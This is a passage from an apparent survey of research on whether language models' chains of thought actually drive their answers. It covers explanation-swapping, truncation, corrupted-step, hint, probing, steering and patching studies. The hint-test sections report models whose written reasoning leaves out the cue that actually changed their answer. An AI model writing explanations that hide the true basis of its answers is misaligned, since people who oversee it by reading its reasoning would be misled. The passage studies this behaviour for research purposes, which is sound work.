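One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The answer is no, and the explanation e is that Poseidon is a god of the sea and Vulcan a god of fire. GPT-4 then wrote a changed question x′, which replaces Vulcan with Neptune. The answer to x′ is yes, and the matching explanation e′ is that both are gods of the sea. The test is to mix the pairs, for example by giving the model the question about Vulcan with the explanation about Neptune.

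Let A(x, e) be the share of cases in which the model gives the correct answer to the *original* question when its input contains question x and explanation e. Then

direct effect = A(x, e) − A(x′, e)

indirect effect = A(x, e) − A(x, e′).

The direct effect is large if altering only the question changes the answer, and the indirect effect is large if altering only the explanation changes it.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. With the swapped explanations it answers 50 correctly, so the indirect effect is 40 percentage points. With its own explanations but the changed questions, it still gives the original answer 80 times, so the direct effect is 10 points. The indirect effect is larger, so this model mostly follows the explanation. The two effects need not add up to the total effect of changing both at once. If changing both leaves only 5 original answers, the total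 effect is 85 points rather than 50, so on some questions the model must change its answer only when the new question comes with the new explanation.

The table gives results for two OpenAI models. Causal understanding is a task from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |
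| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On GSM8K, swapping the explanations reduced ChatGPT's accuracy by four-fifths and GPT-4's by only a quarter. Paul and colleagues read GPT-4's output and found that it treated the altered steps as mistakes and then wrote correct ones. They are right to count this as a failure to follow the explanation, though a careful person would also have set aside an explanation that was about a different problem.

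They also gave explanations written by GPT-4 to twelve models, and the indirect effect on GSM8K ranged from 1.4 points for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to 62.6 for GPT-3.5-Instruct. The effect was 27.5 points for LLaMA-2-7B without the chat training, so training can make a large difference between models of the same size.

The indirect effect was smaller on problems with more steps. For ChatGPT it fell from 65.6 points on two-step problems to 21 on six-step ones, and Paul and colleagues infer that longer reasoning is less faithful. This doesn't quite follow, because the effect can't be larger than the model's original accuracy, which may also have been lower on six-step problems.

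### Four tests on one model

Many later experiments use tests from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where its chains of thought averaged four sentences. They altered the chains in four ways:

- *Truncation*: cut the chain after some sentence and have the model answer from what is left.
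- *Inserted mistakes*: have another model rewrite one sentence with an error in it, delete the rest, and have the tested model continue the chain and answer.
- *Paraphrase*: have a model that doesn't receive the question reword the beginning of the chain, then have the tested model continue.
- *Filler*: replace the whole chain with dots.

In one question, 30% of the people in a country own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the percentage of all people who own at least four. In its original chain, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

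Lanham and colleagues summarize the first two tests with a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over the places where they cut or corrupted the chain. In the table, AQuA is the algebra benchmark called AQUA-RAT above, and LogiQA has logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam. In HellaSwag, the model chooses how a text continues. TruthfulQA has questions that are easy to answer with a common misconception. The last three sets contain school science questions.

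| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without and with the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

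The answers depended on the chain far more for algebra than for easy science questions, which the model could nearly always answer without it. The chain can also change answers without making them more accurate. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, presumably because it made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected. On HellaSwag, it changed answers and made them less accurate on average.

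Paraphrasing the explanation barely changed accuracy, so its wording probably didn't carry useful information beyond its plain meaning. Filler text didn't help this model, though it helps some newer ones a little.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with a chain than without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. A model seems to depend on its chain mostly when it can't solve the problem without one.

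### One corrupted step and a forced continuation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea with a larger version of the inserted-mistake test. They begin with a question that the model has answered correctly in at least three steps. Then they corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and make the model continue from there. For example, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" becomes "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12". They sort the continuations into three groups:

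- *Silent bypass*: the model carries on with 8 apples and never mentions the 7.
- *Self-correction*: the model writes that the problem says 3, not 7, and recovers.
- *Error propagation*: the model carries on with 12 apples and gives a wrong answer.

The researchers corrupted steps a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they wrote errors in words, such as by confidently asserting a wrong option or reversing a conclusion. The next table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, over 21,238 continuations.

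| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the benchmark was for Gemma, the more often a corrupted step led to a wrong answer. Difficulty may not explain this, however, because GSM8K was both the easiest benchmark and the only one with numerical errors, and numerical errors may be less likely to change the answer.

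To separate the two explanations, Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations. They added errors stated in words to GSM8K solutions, asserting a wrong number instead of a wrong option, and added numerical errors to multistep arithmetic, a task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often the errors propagated.

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
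| In words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error propagated more on the harder task than on GSM8K, so weak numerical errors don't explain the low rate on GSM8K. On the harder task, numerical errors did over three times as much damage as errors in words. On two other tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, evaluating Boolean expressions and counting objects, they did slightly less. Jia and Mu suggest that a wrong number disrupts the reasoning only if the task is arithmetic.

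They also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations, and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. The 98.8% includes an effect that comes partly from the type of error, because their difficulty scale puts multistep arithmetic in a top level of its own, and the data at that level contain only numerical errors. With all of BIG-Bench Hard at one level, difficulty still accounts for 97.1%, but GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard differ in many ways besides difficulty.

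Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because all the questions have four options and Jia and Mu used the same kinds of error throughout. Error propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's original accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its original accuracy was 36%. The size of a numerical error made little difference. On multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, compared with 64.5% for more than doubling it.

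### Other models, and how far to trust the labels

Jia and Mu repeated the test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The table gives error propagation, with the model's original accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
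| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama fits the pattern, since all three benchmarks were harder for it than for Gemma, and it followed the corrupted steps more often. The reasoning model is an exception. It had the lowest accuracy on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard but seldom followed an error. Jia and Mu think its training made it routinely check its own work.

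Another possible explanation is that the model may still have had an intact copy of its reasoning. This model first writes a long chain of thought and then a numbered solution, and Jia and Mu corrupted only the numbered solution. If the long chain was still in the input, the model could have relied on it. The model's original accuracy on GSM8K was also far below the published figure of about 85%, and Jia and Mu attribute the gap to their use of greedy decoding.

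All three models are small by current standards, and the test includes only questions that the model first got right. For Gemma, this excluded 14% of the GSM8K questions but 42% of those from BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma had probably only just managed many of the remaining BIG-Bench Hard questions, so almost any disturbance might have led it to a wrong answer. As a check, Jia and Mu measured what share of the words and numbers found only in the corrupted step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, 37.6% did when the final answer was wrong and 27.4% when the model had bypassed the error. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were only 1.7% and 0.8%, which is weak evidence that the model was using the specific error.

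Another language model, Claude Haiku, did much of the sorting between ignored and corrected errors, and the results depended heavily on how its prompt defined a correction. Among the 15,336 continuations in which Gemma didn't follow the error, the share labeled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across definitions. The ambiguous cases are those in which Gemma uses the right number without comment. It may have detected the wrong number and corrected it, or it may never have used it, and the text is the same either way. Two people who labeled 500 continuations mostly called these cases bypass, so the table for Gemma overstates self-correction.

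The two people always agreed with each other on whether an error had propagated, but sometimes disagreed with the automatic labels. On some tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the program had marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations, they found error propagation in 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The benchmarks stay in the same order, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is much smaller, and the sample is too small to measure it well.

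### The point after which the answer stays put

Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5% of those placed three-quarters of the way through. One reason is that an early error can affect more steps. Another may be that the answer is often determined before the chain ends.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for when this happens in three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The questions came from mathematics contests, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. The researchers applied Lanham and colleagues' truncation test at every sentence. They cut the chain after sentence i, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and its probability pᵢ. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence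 with the largest rise in probability, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

For example, suppose the probability is 0.10 with no chain, and then 0.12, 0.15, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92 after each of the first five sentences. The boundary is the third sentence, where the probability rises most. Every chain has a largest rise, so having a boundary doesn't show that the answer arrives suddenly. However, Scalena and colleagues found that the probability usually rises in one jump and then stays high. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13–23% of its chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

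In the first part of a chain, the model sometimes settled fairly confidently on an answer it later dropped. Chains with such a false start were more than twice as long as those without one. After the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often wrote sentences that seemed to question or recheck its answer, but the answer it gave when its reasoning was cut off didn't change. Scalena and colleagues call these sentences *epiphenomenal*, meaning they accompany the answer without influencing it.

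They then corrupted numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME problems, changing each by at most 5. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Steps before the boundary clearly matter more, but the comparison isn't quite even. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the first part, they also removed everything after it. When they corrupted the later part, they left the first part intact, so the model could still take the answer from it. The model doesn't need the later sentences to reach its answer, but errors in them can still change it. When half of the numbers in those sentences were altered, 28% of the answers changed.

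These results show where in a chain the dependence lies, but provide little evidence of how common it is. Scalena and colleagues kept only chains that raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5 on questions it got wrong without a chain. This excludes the easy questions, on which the other experiments found the least dependence. Forcing a model to answer in the middle of a chain may also make it settle on an answer it would otherwise have kept evaluating.

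### Edits that a model is supposed to follow

Some systems are designed for a person to edit the explanation. A teacher might change one line of a grading rubric that a model has filled in, and expect the grade to change too. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits change the answer, using twelve models and four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the explanation into the answer. In one task, grading chemistry answers, the model marks six to eight rubric items as true or false, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the true ones. If someone changes an item worth 2 points from true to false, the grade should fall by 2. Each edit therefore has exactly one correct result, which is rarely the case for edits to ordinary prose.

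The models' answers matched their own unedited explanations fairly often. When Somov and colleagues also required the answer to match the edited explanation, the share that matched fell by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. For Qwen3-235B, the largest model, it fell only from 83% to 70% on chemistry grading, but from 74% to 16% on a programming task.

The programming task gives the model a short Python function and an input. The model writes down the value of each variable as the function runs, then predicts the output. The edit changes one of those values. But the model can also work out the output from the function itself, as the largest one evidently could, so its answer after the edit may well have been the program's true output. Somov and colleagues score that as a failure to follow the explanation, though a programmer would say the model had caught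 a mistake. The chemistry grade is different because the teacher's edit is an instruction.

Some failures on these tasks also occur because adding up a rubric's scores or running a query is difficult without an external program. When a program did this last step, most of the inconsistency disappeared. Firmer instructions in the prompt helped only a little.

The models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one. Selection probably accounts for some of this difference, because Somov and colleagues could repair only explanations that the model had got wrong, and those presumably came from the harder cases.

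Training can make models follow their explanations more closely. Somov and colleagues improved this substantially by training models to prefer answers that matched the edited explanation. Paul and colleagues used a similar method on a 3-billion-parameter T5 model and raised the indirect effect on StrategyQA from 32.2 to 39.9 points.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored its explanation. GPT-4, for example, rejected altered arithmetic. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found many more counterexamples when they disturbed the chains of thought of nine open reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

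One study tested nine models on problems they could all solve, including 600 from mathematics contests. At five points in each chain of reasoning, the researchers inserted a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters or the opening of a chain about something else. The model then continued from the disturbed chain eight times, and counted as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight answers were right. Nearly all the models recovered nearly all the time. Recovery was less common in smaller models and after early disturbances.

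Irrelevant or misleading insertions made some chains more than three times as long, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became more common as the models recovered. A model that ignored the inserted text would not be expected to write so much more. Even though the answer stayed the same, the model must have been using the text in some way.

Von Recum and colleagues also found the opposite problem, that an answer can change even when the meaning of the explanation does not. When another model reworded the whole chain, it kept the content but removed many of the expressions of doubt. The reasoning models then wrote shorter continuations and made more errors. Rewording did no harm in Lanham and colleagues' test, perhaps because four-sentence chains contained little doubt to remove.

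An answer can also survive an edit because the explanation contains the same information twice. The juggler's explanation gives the number of golf balls as 8 and then halves it to get 4. If only the first line is deleted, the model can take the 4 from the second, and if only the second is deleted, it can halve the 8. Neither deletion changes the answer, even if the model relies entirely on the explanation, so showing that reliance would require deleting both lines.

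*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this problem in real chains. When the researchers deleted a single step or replaced it with filler, the model could often still reach the right answer, even if the step was important. They attribute this to redundancy, so their main experiments keep only a chosen set of steps and remove the rest. Long chains restate and recheck results, so they are probably more redundant than the short ones that Lanham and colleagues tested.

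Hiding the question helps distinguish some of these cases. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model gives its final answer from the corrupted chain alone. If the answer is still right, the model must have got it from the chain, either by repairing the error or by using steps the error didn't affect. If the answer is right only when the question is visible, the model relied on the question. It could have ignored the chain or used the question to check it, and this test can't distinguish the two.

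### When the explanation leaves out a cause

The tests so far change the explanation and look at the answer. The better-known hint tests, described earlier, change the question and look at what the explanation mentions. In one such test, from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased the demonstrations toward a particular option. Models shifted their answers toward that option, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Jia and Mu's summary, when these models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

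*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training did. Chua and Evans suspect that the difference comes from how reasoning models are rewarded in training, but they couldn't check this for models whose makers haven't published the details.

An answer can depend on an explanation that fails a hint test because it leaves out the main reason for the answer. Suppose the juggler's question comes with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 8. The model writes, "Half of the 16 balls are blue golf balls, so there are 8," and answers 8. The explanation doesn't mention the professor's remark, which caused the bad step that led to the answer. Correcting that step might well change the answer to 4.

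Conversely, a model could pass the hint test even though editing its explanation would not change its answer. It could write that a professor favors 8, go through some working, and then give an answer it had reached some other way.

Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's effect passes through an explanation that never mentions it. They had the model write one explanation e without the hint and another, eₕ, with it. Then they put eₕ after the question *without* the hint:

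indirect effect = P(hinted answer | x, eₕ) − P(hinted answer | x, e).

This input doesn't contain the hint, so if the hinted answer still becomes more likely, the hint must have influenced the answer through the explanation. The first tests used the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and similar ones for the other options. The hinted answer became more likely for all three small models and all three sets of questions in those tests.

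Hints influenced the answer both directly and through the explanation, and the balance depended on the kind of hint. When a line of metadata in the prompt gave away the answer, most of the effect was direct, so the explanation was closer to a rationalization. When the hint was a black square next to the suggested option and next to the correct options in the demonstrations, most of the effect passed through the explanation. The metadata result differed in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, where the explanation written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

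By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the small models' explanations were unfaithful in the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava think many were only incomplete, so they sampled repeatedly and counted how often at least one explanation mentioned the hint. With 16 samples and the professor's hint, the figure was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two small models. When the hint was black squares or metadata, more samples hardly raised the figure. The labels are also rough, because the model that judged whether an explanation mentioned the hint was often wrong when checked against Zaman and Srivastava's own reading. Even for Gemma-3-4B, a person who reads only one explanation could easily get one that leaves out the professor.

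## Do a model's internal states show that it uses its explanation?

When a model gives the same answer after someone edits its explanation, readers often can't tell from the finished text whether the model corrected the edit or never used the explanation. The difference should show up in the model's *activations*, the numbers that make up its internal states as it processes each token. Researchers who have a model's weights can record these numbers and also change them partway through a run.

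The results so far are not decisive. Small models' internal states often indicate the likely answer before the models write any reasoning, but that early answer can still change when the reasoning contradicts it.

### Three tools for looking inside a model

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for many questions, label each question with the answer the model went on to give, and train the classifier to predict the label. If the classifier also predicts the model's answers to new questions, the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use it.

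*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) give an example in *How to think step-by-step*. After "John and Mary went to the park. John passed the bottle to", a model should write "Mary". If the prompt has Anne in place of Mary, it should write "Anne". The researchers then rerun the Anne prompt, but replace the activations at one layer with those from the Mary prompt. If the output changes to "Mary", the activations at that layer carry the name to the answer. Patching can therefore show that a model uses particular information. Brauer and colleagues used a form of patching when they transplanted activations between filler positions.

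*Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations, which are lists of numbers, while the model runs. For example, one can subtract the average activation for "no" questions from the average for "yes" questions, then add some multiple of the difference. If the model then answers yes more often, that direction can influence the answer. This is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the information, because steering may create activations that would never otherwise occur. A large enough change in any direction can also alter the answer, so a fair test includes random directions of the same size.

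*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the correlations that probes find with the "definitive causal claims" that patching allows. "Definitive" is too strong, because a patch shows the effect of one change at one place, and mixing two runs can produce a state that neither run would normally reach.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models settle on an answer before they explain it. They used five small models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question:

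- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the bombardment of Iwo Jima
- whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of three objects
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up."

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. Cox and colleagues built the probe from 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others. Its score is the chance that it gives a higher reading to a question the model would answer yes than to one it would answer no. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

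They also edited the chain of thought for 50 correct answers per model and task. In one version they replaced it with dots, and in another they made small changes so that it implied the wrong answer. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | Probe score before the reasoning | Accuracy without and with the chain | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a false chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
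| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 85.8% → 85.6% | 1% | 18% |
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% → 79.6% | 7% | 68% |
| Sports | 0.910 | 72.2% → 81.5% | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% → 78.2% | 6% | 32% |

The probe could predict nearly every answer in advance on tasks where the chain added almost nothing to accuracy. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models had usually computed their answer before they began to write, except on logical deduction, where the models seem to have computed it while writing.

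That reading fits the averages better than it fits the individual models. On logical deduction, the larger Gemma gained the most from its chain, rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, and it also had the highest probe score, 0.878. The smaller Gemma gained nothing and had the lowest probe score, 0.688. A low score may sometimes mean that a model has no reliable way of reaching an answer.

The figures for anachronisms are the most informative because the two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. The answer could be read almost perfectly from the model's internal states before it began reasoning, yet a false chain of reasoning overturned two-thirds of the correct answers. Cox and colleagues accept that the model can still revise its early answer. The early answer is perhaps best described as a first guess, which the model usually keeps because its own reasoning seldom contradicts it.

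The result with dots is less informative than it looks. The dots changed only 6% of answers on logical deduction, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-point gain in accuracy from the chain. Cox and colleagues think the prompt with dots was probably easier than the one used to measure accuracy without a chain, because it still contained four worked demonstrations, while the other prompt had none of their reasoning.

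### Pushing the model toward the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues then used the probe's direction to steer the models. They took questions a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations toward the opposite answer, at one layer and at every token after the prompt. In all 20 combinations of model and task, this flipped more answers than pushing in a random direction. Strong random pushes also flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing between two options. Random pushes flipped fewer answers in the larger models, so the contrast was clearest there.

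The explanations often changed too. In one case, the model had to judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. It rejected the sentence without a push, but when pushed toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

To see how common this was, Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge explanations from runs in which steering had flipped the answer. It decided whether each explanation contained a false statement and whether the answer followed from it. The results for a random sample of 200 were:

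| | Answer follows | Answer doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| No false statement | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false statement | 47 | 108 |

Of the 200 explanations, 155 (78%) contained something false. This only roughly measures how often steering changed the explanation along with the answer, because the judge did not compare each explanation with the original. The largest group, which grew as the steering got stronger, includes a lot of incoherent text. When the judge classified the same 200 explanations again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label.

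In 40 cases the explanation was true but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they are. Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model reached its answer without using the explanation. But the push continued while the model was writing its answer, so it could have changed the final "yes" or "no" directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer begins.

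The 47 cases like Messi's allow the opposite interpretation. Once the text states that Messi plays basketball, "plausible" is the sensible answer, so the push may have changed the answer by changing the explanation. Giving the same model the altered explanation without the push would test this, much as Zaman and Srivastava did with explanations written under a hint. Without such a test, steering shows that the early information can shape both the explanation and the answer, but not how much the answer depends on the explanation.

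### Patching the explanation layer by layer

Patching can test that dependence more directly. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran models on a prompt with reasoning and on the same question without it. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning.

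Call the fall from patching the explanation Dₑ and the average fall from the control patches D_c. Their *CoT Mediation Index* for a layer is

CMI = (Dₑ − D_c) / (Dₑ + D_c),

with negative values, and cases where both falls are tiny, set to zero. If patching the explanation lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. An index of zero means that the explanation's positions mattered no more than others at that layer.

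The table gives results for six of the eleven models tested on StrategyQA. The last column is the average share of layers with an index above zero.

| Model | Average index | Layers with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

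In most models, the effect appeared in only a few layers. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored much higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the smaller model's higher score to its training for reasoning. They describe the models with scores near the bottom as bypassing their explanations, writing plausible reasoning but relying on it very little.

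The experiment doesn't support that description, mainly because the models didn't write the reasoning. For StrategyQA, the reasoning consisted of facts, subquestions and evidence from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." For GSM8K, which was tested only with DialoGPT-large, an old Microsoft chat model, the worked solutions also came from a data file. The index was zero on 5 of the 20 GSM8K problems, and its highest value was 0.87. For TruthfulQA, the "reasoning" was just the instruction to think step by step. The index was zero for 17 of the 20 scored answers and below 0.01 for the rest, but the models had no steps to rely on.

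The patched positions also don't correspond, because a prompt without reasoning is shorter and has a different word, or nothing at all, at the same position. In the StrategyQA prompts, the words just after the question are "Final answer:" and the answer itself. Copying activations from there could give the model the answer and hide the harm from removing the reasoning. The models phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B also have identical figures in every column, which looks like a copying error.

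Even a well-made patch can fail to detect that a model depends on its explanation. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that attention moves information between tokens, so by a later layer the model may already have copied what it needs out of the explanation. The useful information may also be spread over many tokens, so *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches every token of the chain and groups the results by part of speech. The computation required grows with the length of the chain, which helps explain why samples in this kind of work are small. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used 20 StrategyQA questions for each model.

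### Features shared by direct and explained answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal activations when it answers directly and when it answers after an explanation. The numbers in a single activation are hard to interpret, so they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a small number of *features* from a very large set. Many of these features respond to a recognizable topic or kind of text.

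Their method has three steps:

1. Record the features active at the point where the model gives a direct answer.
2. Have the model write a chain of thought, and record the features active at the same point after it.
3. Remove the features common to both from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect (Δp) is 0.6. Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as a sign of faithfulness, because it means the concepts active after the explanation also support the model's direct answer.

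They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, LogiQA, OpenBookQA and the easy ARC questions. Removing the shared features substantially lowered the answer's probability, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. The effect usually peaked in the middle to late layers, such as layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B on LogiQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect differed by up to 0.3 between neighboring layers, so a result from one layer can be misleading.

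The amount of overlap poorly predicted its effect. Examples with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. This illustrates that finding information in a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it.

But Δp doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the explanation. A model that ignored its chain of thought and worked out the answer from the question again would use much the same features in both runs. Removing them would hurt both answers, so Δp would be high. To avoid confusing faithfulness with gains in accuracy, Wang and colleagues also kept only questions on which the direct and explained answers agreed, which excluded every case in which the explanation changed the answer.

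Their results on model size fit this interpretation. Within a family, larger models generally had a higher Δp, and Wang and colleagues call them more faithful. But in the text-based tests by Lanham and colleagues, the larger model usually changed its answer less often when given a chain of thought. These findings are compatible if Δp shows that two ways of answering share the same machinery, while the text-based tests show whether the chain affects the answer.

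Some of the shared features never appeared in the written explanation. In one LogiQA question, a passage describes a crisis in Chinese folk art, and the correct conclusion is that folk culture needs protection. The shared features in Gemma-2-9B included one for Chinese names in Latin letters and one for exam text translated from Chinese. Explaining the answer doesn't require mentioning either, so a feature missing from the explanation is not necessarily a concealed reason for the answer.

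### Several routes to the same word

Dutta and colleagues traced the routes that information takes inside Llama-2 7B. They used puzzles about invented creatures so that the model couldn't answer from memory. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, and Max is a lempus. The question is whether Max is bright. In its chain of thought, the model restates that Max is a lempus and lempuses are tumpuses, infers that Max is a tumpus, and concludes that Max is bright.

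Dutta and colleagues concentrated on *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. The model has 1,024 of them, and could still write most of each chain correctly with only about 400 working. For each word of the chain, they looked for heads whose output favored the right word, then traced where those heads had got that word. All the heads that wrote answers were in the second half of the network.

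Several attention heads often supplied the same word from different places. After "Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a", the word "tumpus" is available both in the question and in the sentence the model has just written. The heads drew mainly on the question when a step only copied a fact, but they also drew on the model's own text when a step inferred something new. A few early heads took the word from the demonstrations, where it played a different role, and these became less common as the chain went on.

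The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) and Jia and Mu both describe this as a model solving the problem directly from the question while also following the steps. Dutta and colleagues' finding is narrower and concerns where the model gets the next word of each step. They didn't switch off individual routes, because other parts of a network can take over when one stops working. Their evidence shows that the model reads its own chain, but not how much worse the answer would be if it couldn't.

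### An addition, a square root and a cosine

The most detailed cases come from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing part of it with a more interpretable network of 30 million features. They graphed how the features influenced one another on a single prompt, then suppressed some of them in the original model to check the graph's predictions.

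In the earlier example of 36 + 59, the model described carrying the 1. Inside the model, one path estimated the size of the result by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another path computed only the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation from its volume number. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so the model was using the feature and not merely representing it.

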